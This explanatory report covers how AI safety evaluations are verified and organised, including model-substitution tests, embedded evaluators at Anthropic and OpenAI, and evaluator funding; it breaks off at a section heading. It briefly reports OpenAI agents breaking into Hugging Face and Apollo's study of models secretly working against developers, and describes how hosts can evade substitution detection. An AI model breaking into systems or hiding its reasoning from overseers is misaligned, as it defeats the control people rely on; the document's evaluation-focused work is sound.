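# Decentralised AI safety evaluation and how to verify that an evaluation was run

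## What an evaluation result claims and how each part can be false

In decentralised AI safety evaluation, several independent parties test an AI model, rather than only the company that built it. Verifying an evaluation is a separate task, in which someone who was not present for the test confirms afterwards that it happened as reported. Both are needed because outsiders may have no way to check a result that a company announces. Suppose a company says its new model refused 90% of a set of dangerous requests, but the model runs on the company's own computers, the requests are secret, and no outsider watched the test. Regulators, customers and other governments can then either trust the number or ignore it.

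Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define evaluations as systematic assessments of the performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts of an AI model or system. A safety evaluation focuses on harm, for example whether a model can help a beginner make a pathogen, or whether it refuses to. It is often a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish this kind of measurement from verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation methods are themselves still new. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance in January 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

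### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine its output for a given input, and a large model has many billions of them. The function takes the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a score for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, so an answer of 100 tokens takes 100 passes. Because each pass takes all the earlier tokens as input, one different token near the start can change the rest of the answer.

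The picking step, sampling, has a setting named temperature. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, the software chooses it with probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose only two tokens are in contention, with scores 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance, and at 0.5 it has 88%. At zero the software always takes the top token, which should make the output repeatable but often doesn't. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns outside evaluators that outputs vary even at temperature zero. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. One cause it gives is that the provider's machines process requests in batches. Batching can change the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and when two tokens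 are almost tied, a difference in the last digit is enough to swap them. Two honest runs of the same test can therefore disagree, which makes dishonest runs harder to detect.

Most users access a model only through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program make requests to another. They send prompts and receive text back. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private, while developers of open-weight models publish them for download, so that any number of companies can host the model and sell access to it. In both cases, the caller of an API ordinarily cannot see the weights behind it.

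Hosts have a financial reason to alter those weights by quantising them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version can run on cheaper machines. The rounding changes the outputs, usually a little. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It scored 51.4%, against 58.9% for the 16-bit version, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

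Epoch AI, a research organisation, found much wider gaps between hosts, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The open-weight model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on a set of graduate-level science questions through some of the 15 hosts tested and less than 40% through others. The causes were mostly mundane, such as empty or truncated responses and lower token limits than advertised, but they make the model name a host gives weak evidence of what is running.

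### The claim and the people behind it

An evaluation claim has four parts, (M, D, P, R): model M, run on test D under procedure P, gave result R. The procedure covers everything between the questions and the score, including how the evaluator words the prompts, the sampling settings, the number of attempts and the grading rule. For a simple test the result is an average,

R = (1/N) Σ_i g(x_i, y_i),

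where x_i is one of N prompts, y_i is the answer that M gives to it under P, and g is the grade, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

The running example is a test of 500 prompts, the same number Schnabl and colleagues used per benchmark. Each prompt requests dangerous help, and a refusal counts as a pass. The published result is 450 refusals, or 90%. Each answer is 100 tokens long, so the test produces 50,000 output tokens. This is small by the standards of AI testing, but it takes 50,000 separate passes through the model, one per output token, and a verifier who wants to be certain of the result has to account for every pass.

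Such a claim involves several parties. The developer trains the model and holds its weights. The test author writes the prompts and the grading rules. The host runs the model on its computers; for a closed-weight model, this is usually the developer or a cloud company working with it. The evaluator sends the prompts, collects the answers and reports the result. The grader, which can be a person, a simple program or, increasingly, another language model, marks the answers. The verifier later checks the claim. One organisation often fills several of these roles, and a developer that tests its own model on its own questions fills all of them except verifier.

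### Five questions about one number

An evaluation result claims that the answers came from the named model, but a host can answer the evaluator's prompts with a different one, a practice known as model substitution. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) explains that a high-performing model may cost more to serve, which tempts a provider to advertise one model and deliver another. In a safety test, the provider may be tempted to show the evaluator a more cautious model than the one it sells. Substitution can also happen by accident, through a faulty server or an undisclosed quantised copy. The International Network's guidance recommends comparing scores from a small trial with the developer's own figures and investigating large discrepancies. This will catch a faulty server, but it doesn't help if the developer's figures are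 themselves in doubt.

*Was this the test?* If the questions leak before the test, a developer can train on them, which inflates scores. Bengio and colleagues call this data contamination. It can happen by accident, because public benchmark questions circulate on the web and training data comes largely from the web. A model trained on the 500 dangerous requests in the example could refuse all of them but comply with a new one. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk. NIST (2026) has started a programme that tests volunteered models in a sequestered environment, on data their developers have not seen. NIST supplies the data and metrics and does the scoring. However, when questions are private, outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluator used the test it named or an easier one.

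*Was it run as stated?* South and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can make up the outputs or the average score, and a reader of the published figure would see no difference. An evaluator can also cheat by running 50 of the 500 prompts and guessing the rest, or by copying another evaluator's numbers. There seem to be no public cases of this in AI safety testing, but an evaluator on a fixed fee who skips nine tenths of the prompts saves about nine tenths of the computing cost, and the temptation is greater when strangers are paid to do the work.

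Incomplete runs also happen for innocent reasons. The Decoder reports that OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini, because of "infrastructure challenges". With the same gap in the example, 450 refusals out of 477 prompts would give a score of 94.3%. The score on the full 500 could be anywhere from 90.0% to 94.6%, depending on how the model would have responded to the missing 23 prompts.

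*Were all runs reported?* This is the question I would expect most honest-looking claims to fail, so the arithmetic deserves a moment.

Suppose the model refuses each of the 500 prompts with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The score then varies by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points. A developer who runs the test ten times and publishes only the highest score will on average publish about 92%, even though no number they publish is false.

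Repeated runs can be legitimate, because evaluators have to try different prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do (elicitation). The International Network advises them to do this on different questions from those used for the final score. It also recommends preregistration, in which the evaluator fixes the plan before collecting the data. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report evaluations, includes a question about whether anyone ran the test on earlier versions of the model and left the results out. All of these measures depend on the evaluator's candour, and the evaluator may not have the final say. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

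An evaluation result can be accurate for the model tested but not apply to the model people now use. The developer may have tested a pre-release version or updated the weights since the test. It may also have changed the system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access, so its behaviour can change while the weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

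### Why not publish everything?

Publishing the weights, questions, code and transcripts would settle much of this, because anyone with enough computing power could then repeat the test. People already do this when the model is open-weight and the benchmark is public. But the parties to a safety evaluation have secrets, often for good reason, and keep them from one another as well as from the public.

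The public's distrust of the developer is the most familiar case. A developer judges whether its model is safe to release while also wanting to release it on schedule. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. But the weights are the developer's main asset, and it cannot call them back once it has published them. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of controls on AI models in use, finds that such retraining removes the safeguards built into the model.

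The developer fears that the test author will copy the model's weights, and the test author fears that the developer will train on the questions. Running the test requires a computer that holds both the weights and the questions, and whoever controls an ordinary computer can read what is on it. Schnabl and colleagues design for this situation. In their setting, the developer won't share its weights, the auditor shares its test only with a regulator, and the hardware belongs to a third party that neither the developer nor the auditor trusts.

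Transcripts are sensitive too, because they contain dangerous answers if the model complied with any of the dangerous requests. South and colleagues also worry that a competitor could train a copycat model on published outputs.

The problem gets worse between states because a government may have both the motive and the means to help a domestic company deceive foreign inspectors. Ansari treats agreements between states as a separate scenario, with the particular advantage that the parties can set up shared certification authorities and recognise each other's certificates. These arrangements require evidence that both sides accept, and neither side is likely to accept an unsupported assurance from the other's laboratory.

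### What hashes and signatures can do

Cryptography offers a partial workaround for the secrecy. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for SHA-256, a common hash function. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its weights as a commitment to that exact file without revealing the file itself. If the developer later shows the weights to an inspector, the inspector can hash them and compare the result with the published hash. If a file has only a few possible contents, such as "pass" or "fail", an outsider could hash each one and see which matches. To prevent this, the person making the commitment adds a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeps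 that string secret until they reveal the file.

A signer computes a digital signature from a file and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that exact file.

In the example, the developer could publish a hash of the weights, the test author a hash of the 500 prompts and the evaluator a hash of the procedure, all before the test. The evaluator could then sign the result afterwards. None of them could swap a file undetected, but the hashes and signature would not prove that the test was run, and the evaluator could still sign an invented score. *MemStrata* (2026), a paper on a memory system for language models, was released with hashed and signed records. It acknowledges that these records expose later changes but do not stop a malicious reporter from fabricating a run or picking the favourable ones. Hashes also do not show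 how similar two files are. A quantised copy of a model has a hash unrelated to the original's, so a mismatch does not show whether the host rounded the weights or replaced the model.

The missing evidence would show that these weights, given these prompts, produced these answers, and that the reported runs were the only ones. Researchers have several kinds of methods for supplying parts of this evidence, and most of them were on the programme of the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) in San Francisco.

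- Outside statistical tests send prompts through the API and compare the pattern of answers with that of a known model.
- Re-execution repeats all or part of the computation on trusted equipment and compares the results.
- Attested hardware runs the test in a sealed area of a chip, which signs a statement of what software it loaded and what came out.
- Zero-knowledge proofs show mathematically that the committed weights produced the answers, without revealing the weights.
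- Staked networks have several strangers do the same work and take a deposit from anyone they catch cheating.
- Transparency logs keep a public record of runs in which nobody can delete an entry unnoticed.

The simplest precaution needs no cryptography at all: several organisations with different interests run the same test and compare what they get.

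## How networks of evaluators are organised

Asking several organisations to run the same test is only useful if they are free to disagree with the developer. How free they are depends on who writes the test, holds the model, runs the prompts, grades the answers, pays for the work and publishes the result. There are broadly four ways to divide these jobs.

| Structure | Writes the test | Holds the model | Runs it | Grades it | Pays | Publishes |
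|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central body | The body or its contractor | Developer | The body or its contractor | The body or its contractor | Usually a government | The body |
| A federation of recognised bodies | Members, to a common method | Developer | Each member | Each member, to common rules | Each member's own funders | Each member, or all of them jointly |
| Evaluators embedded in a developer | Evaluator, within an agreed scope | Developer | Evaluator, on the developer's machines | Evaluator | Developer or donors | Evaluator, after any redactions by the developer |
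| A network open to anyone | Any participant | Any host | Any participant | Other participants | Whoever orders the test | The network, to a public record |

Real arrangements often mix these. In the first three, the developer usually keeps the model, so even a large group of evaluators tends to depend on one company for access.

### Government institutes and the bodies they recognise

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a central body that has delegated some of its testing. Under the agreement announced in Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the institute and the company develop tests together and Scale runs them. A developer can take the tests once and choose to share the results with institutes in other countries. Scale argues that this saves governments the cost of building their own testing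 infrastructure. But if several governments accept the same result, a mistake by the contractor affects all of them.

Governments have also formed a federation, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have held joint testing exercises and write common guidance. UK AISI, the British government's institute, reported that members finished their first best-practice document, meant to make different evaluators' results easier to compare, around the time of a meeting in Seoul.

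The members are not equally influential. In December 2025, CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego where members reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing, which NIST (2026) said reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. NIST added that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the network. That is normal for a government agency, but it means ten members following one method may be less independent of each other than they look.

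A government can also recognise private evaluators. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in June 2025 that governments license "independent verification organizations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. California's governor signed two bills along these lines in September 2026 (CNBC, 2026). One creates a framework for the organisations, and the other, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed both. Connecticut and Virginia have taken similar steps, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, includes a federal version. In Europe, the AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that the act's code of practice goes further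 and describes situations that call for an independent assessment.

Evaluators have started to set their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI models. Several evaluators have adopted a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions and calls for them to disclose how they worked and any conflicts of interest. According to one of these disclosures, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reported that SecureBio cut the scope of its work and then got four days.

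AEF-1 let readers see that SecureBio had little time, but it did not get SecureBio more. An evaluator that refuses bad terms may lose access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

### Evaluators inside the developer

An evaluator that sees only the finished model cannot tell how the developer trained it or how it behaved inside the company. Embedded evaluators work on the developer's premises, with some of the access its staff have.

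METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk that people will lose control of AI, had partial access of this kind before the term became common. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read their written reasoning and review unpublished evidence. METR gave each company a private report. Each company could decide which of its secrets went into the public version, but had no editorial control over it.

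The push for deeper access followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI allowed two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

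On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the pledge and promised "employee-like access". On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord left open how much those evaluators would see.

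On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. This lets outsiders examine the evidence that Anthropic won't publish, and then report their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

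Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish, and this tier includes SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can contest.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors:

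- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is placing six people in the company for four months.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. A second METR study, on OpenAI's monitoring systems, still depends on an agreement about its scope.
- Transluce is checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over about six weeks.
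- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is monitoring training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The Apollo agreement has the most detailed public terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

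The most restrictive rule covers conversations. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The blogger thezvi quotes these terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and concludes that the assessors are credible and the work valuable, but that it falls well short of Altman's pledge.

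Another critic, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

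By early December one of the assessors was also complaining. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the scope of the whole evaluation to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented what was only the initial access. Chen said the evaluators have access to the company's largest training run so far, as well as transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Neither man has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell how much of the dispute is over access already denied and how much is over access still being negotiated. Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If so, Apollo's right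 to explain its limits will be important, because readers could otherwise mistake an inconclusive report for one that found no problems.

More access would not make up for having too few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Employee-level access lets evaluators see as many documents as an employee can, and a small team will leave some of them unread. Krell compared this with large banks, which have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, since six people inside will find things that nobody outside could, but if they report no problems in some part of the company, that is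 weak evidence that the part is safe.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, so it matters whether employees feel safe talking to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, wrote that the company told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing, and "talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too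 much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies doing so.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed this. It also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including continued work with outside evaluators.

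Neither side seems to have published anything that settles the matter. A company has to be able to enforce confidentiality, but it could use the same rules to discourage contact with evaluators. The effect on other staff is the same either way. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outside groups. An approved list of contacts could protect employees by making clear which conversations are allowed, but the company would also learn who spoke to the evaluators.

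Evaluators who need no invitation avoid these problems. Anyone with an account can send prompts to a public model, and a staked network would pay strangers to do it. Their evaluations are less thorough because they can't see unreleased models or training records, or meet staff. They may also face legal risk. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that a workshop held by Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in October 2024 called for legal "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have some such protections.

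### Who pays the evaluators

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, CNBC reported. Donors may pay a commitment over several years, so the figures are not quite comparable, but the increase is clearly large. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it examines employ thousands.

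METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it accepts free access and computing credits. It has disclosed that these give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, that it shares a building with some of their employees, and that some people who worked directly on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with AI company staff.

METR's record suggests that these ties have not stopped it from criticising developers. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence about the level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its deepest access. However, Anthropic's report rested substantially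 on unpublished evidence, and METR's review did not examine whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's October criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company. Anthropic has acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund this work and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

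Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each large developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. As a warning, they cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. A fund would break the link between a developer and its assessor, but every assessor would depend on the same fund, so its managers' views about which risks deserve attention would affect the whole field.

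### What several evaluators add

Suppose n evaluators measure the same quantity, such as the refusal rate on the 500-prompt test. Each result differs from the true rate by an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average is

(1/n²) × [n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] = s² (r + (1 − r)/n).

If the evaluators' errors are independent (r = 0), averaging ten results reduces the variance to a tenth of a single evaluator's variance, s². If the errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, the variance is still 0.55 s², slightly worse than two independent evaluators would achieve. Adding evaluators reduces only the variance from errors they don't share, so the total can't fall below r s².

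Suppose each evaluator's score has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, from chance and from differences in prompting and grading. If ten evaluators' scores are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If the scores are correlated at r = 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is 3.0 points.

Correlation also makes the evaluators look more reliable than they are, because an error that all ten share does not appear as disagreement between them. At r = 0.5, the standard deviation among their ten scores would be only about 2.8 points. Someone who assumed independence would divide that by √10 and report an uncertainty of 0.9 points, less than a third of the true 3.0.

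Evaluators can make the same errors for several reasons. If all ten evaluators use one endpoint (the address to which an API's users send their requests) and the host is running the wrong model there, all ten will test the wrong model. If they share a harness, the software that sends prompts and records answers, a bug that counts empty replies as refusals will raise every score. A common funder can lead them all to neglect the same risk. Avoiding shared errors is in tension with the international network's guidance, because a shared method makes results easier to compare but also makes the evaluators' errors more alike. One solution is for evaluators to agree on what to measure and how to report it, while each writes its own software and gets its own access.

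Evaluators can also add value without repeating each other's work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists extra expertise among the benefits of outside assessment, alongside methodological independence. OpenAI's four assessors mostly look at different parts of the problem. This widens the coverage, but the formula hardly applies because hardly any of their findings will get a second, independent measurement. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a blind spot in its methods would affect what the public learns about both companies.

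Rival developers can also evaluate each other. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes how the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August 2025. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models respected the order of priority among instructions but did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Competitors have a motive to find faults in each other's models, which a paid contractor lacks, but two companies that test each other regularly might learn to go easy on each other.

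The remaining argument for spreading evaluation across several organisations is political. A single government institute is likely to change its priorities when its government does, and a single private evaluator can lose access to models or funding. With several evaluators in different countries, a developer or government that wanted to suppress a finding would have to influence all of them.

### What a larger network costs

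Every evaluator that runs the full test has to hold the dangerous prompts. If each has a 2% chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with one evaluator and 18% with ten. A leak could help someone cause harm and would spoil the test. If the test has 500 prompts, the organisers could limit the damage by giving each of the ten evaluators only 50. The pooled score would still be based on 500 answers, but no evaluator would check another's share, which was much of the reason for having ten.

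Evaluators also vary in skill. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Fathom's chief executive, and good evaluators are hard to find outside the developers' own circles. Averaging evaluators' results is the wrong way to determine whether a model can do something dangerous. If nine evaluators fail to get working instructions for a pathogen and the tenth succeeds, the model has the capability, and the other nine results mostly show how hard it was to elicit. A large network of weak evaluators could miss the capability entirely and create false confidence that the model is safe.

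When several evaluators divide the work, some questions can go unexamined. Each of OpenAI's four assessors has an agreed scope, and thezvi points out that none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap would remain even if each assessor did its job well, and the public might reasonably assume that one of the four assessors inside the company had covered it. Giving one organisation overall responsibility, or at least publishing a list of what nobody examined, would reduce this risk.

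Developers may also shop for a favourable evaluator. If four honest, independent evaluators produce scores that vary by the same 4 points around a true refusal rate of 90%, the highest score will be about 94% on average, so a developer that quotes only that score gains about 4 points. Over time, the developer can also learn which evaluators are lenient and stop inviting the others. Fathom's chief executive told CNBC that, without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for income could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

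A register of approved auditors doesn't prevent this if the developer can still choose from the list. In Koivula and Tlaie's plan, the fund chooses, and assessors who work with a single company must rotate after a set period. Where developers do choose, they could at least publish each evaluator's name before the work starts, so that a missing report is noticeable.

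## Testing from outside which model is answering

An evaluator who can reach a model only through its API has to infer from the answers which model wrote them. One answer is weak evidence, because the genuine model could have produced almost any text by chance. Over many answers, a model with different weights will produce some tokens more often than the genuine model would, and others less often.

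Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state the problem as a hypothesis test. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) the probability that the API does. The null hypothesis is that the host is honest:

H₀: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x of the kind being tested.

The evaluator compares answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the advertised model, known as the reference. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the API and the reference have the same distribution of answers for every prompt, and the alternative is that the distributions differ for some prompts. The comparison gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the host is honest. The evaluator rejects H₀ when the p-value is below a level set in advance, usually 5%,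 so about one honest host in 20 will fail by chance. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a substitution.

A host can make detection harder by substituting only some of the time, which Cai and colleagues call randomised substitution. If q is the share of requests that the substitute answers, then

P_actual = (1 − q) P_spec + q P_alt,

where P_alt belongs to the substitute. As q falls, the mixture gets closer to the genuine model, but the host also gains less. With a substitute that costs a fifth as much to run, a host that sets q at 0.2 saves 16% of its computing bill.

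### Asking the model, and recognising its style

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models questions such as "Who are you?" 500 times each. The models usually gave their family name and developer correctly, but they were right about their size or whether they were quantised less than 5% of the time. A host can also override the answer with a system prompt, a hidden instruction added before the user's text. When the researchers told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly much less often, though some occasionally contradicted the instruction.

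A text classifier identifies a model by the style of its answers rather than by what the model claims. The evaluator collects thousands of answers from known models and trains a second, smaller model to tell them apart. Earlier research reported about 98% accuracy between unrelated models and about 80% between larger and smaller models in the same series. Cai and colleagues tested the method on quantised copies of four models, each in two 8-bit formats, training four kinds of classifier on 10,000 answers per version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers can therefore expose a host that has swapped Llama for Mistral, but not one that has rounded Llama's weights to 8 bits.

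### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the two sets of answers directly, with no classifier to train. They measure the distance between the sets with a statistic named the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a given prompt, let y and y′ be two answers from the reference, and z and z′ two answers from the API. Then

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)],

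where E is an average over many pairs and k is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple kernel based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where both answers have the same token:

k(y, z) = Σ_i 1{y_i = z_i}.

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers also match at 12, but a reference answer and an API answer match at only 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the same model wrote both sets of answers, all three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero.

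To test whether 6 is too large to be chance, the evaluator can use a permutation test. The evaluator pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the statistic, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If one model wrote all the answers, the original split was no different from a random one, and many of the recalculated values should be at least 6. The p-value is the fraction of recalculated values that are at least 6.

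In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article, and sampled ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt. That is at most 12,500 tokens, a quarter of the length of the 500-prompt safety test. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It also detected light retraining more than half the time after one pass through the training data.

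They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed from those of the weights that Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the outputs of its Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that one of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded that company. A host can fail without meaning to deceive anyone, because a badly implemented temperature setting also changes the outputs. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would change them.

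Cai and colleagues later ran nearly the same test on 8-bit copies of three small models (7 to 8 billion weights), with less encouraging results. Its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, even when every answer came from the copy. They computed p-values by permutation, which Gao and colleagues say can reduce power somewhat, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The test started out stronger on two models with 70 billion weights, so they used these to study mixing. When q fell to 0.2, the power dropped to about 5%, no better than flagging hosts at random, so the host in the earlier example could keep its 16% saving with little risk.

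### Ranking each answer

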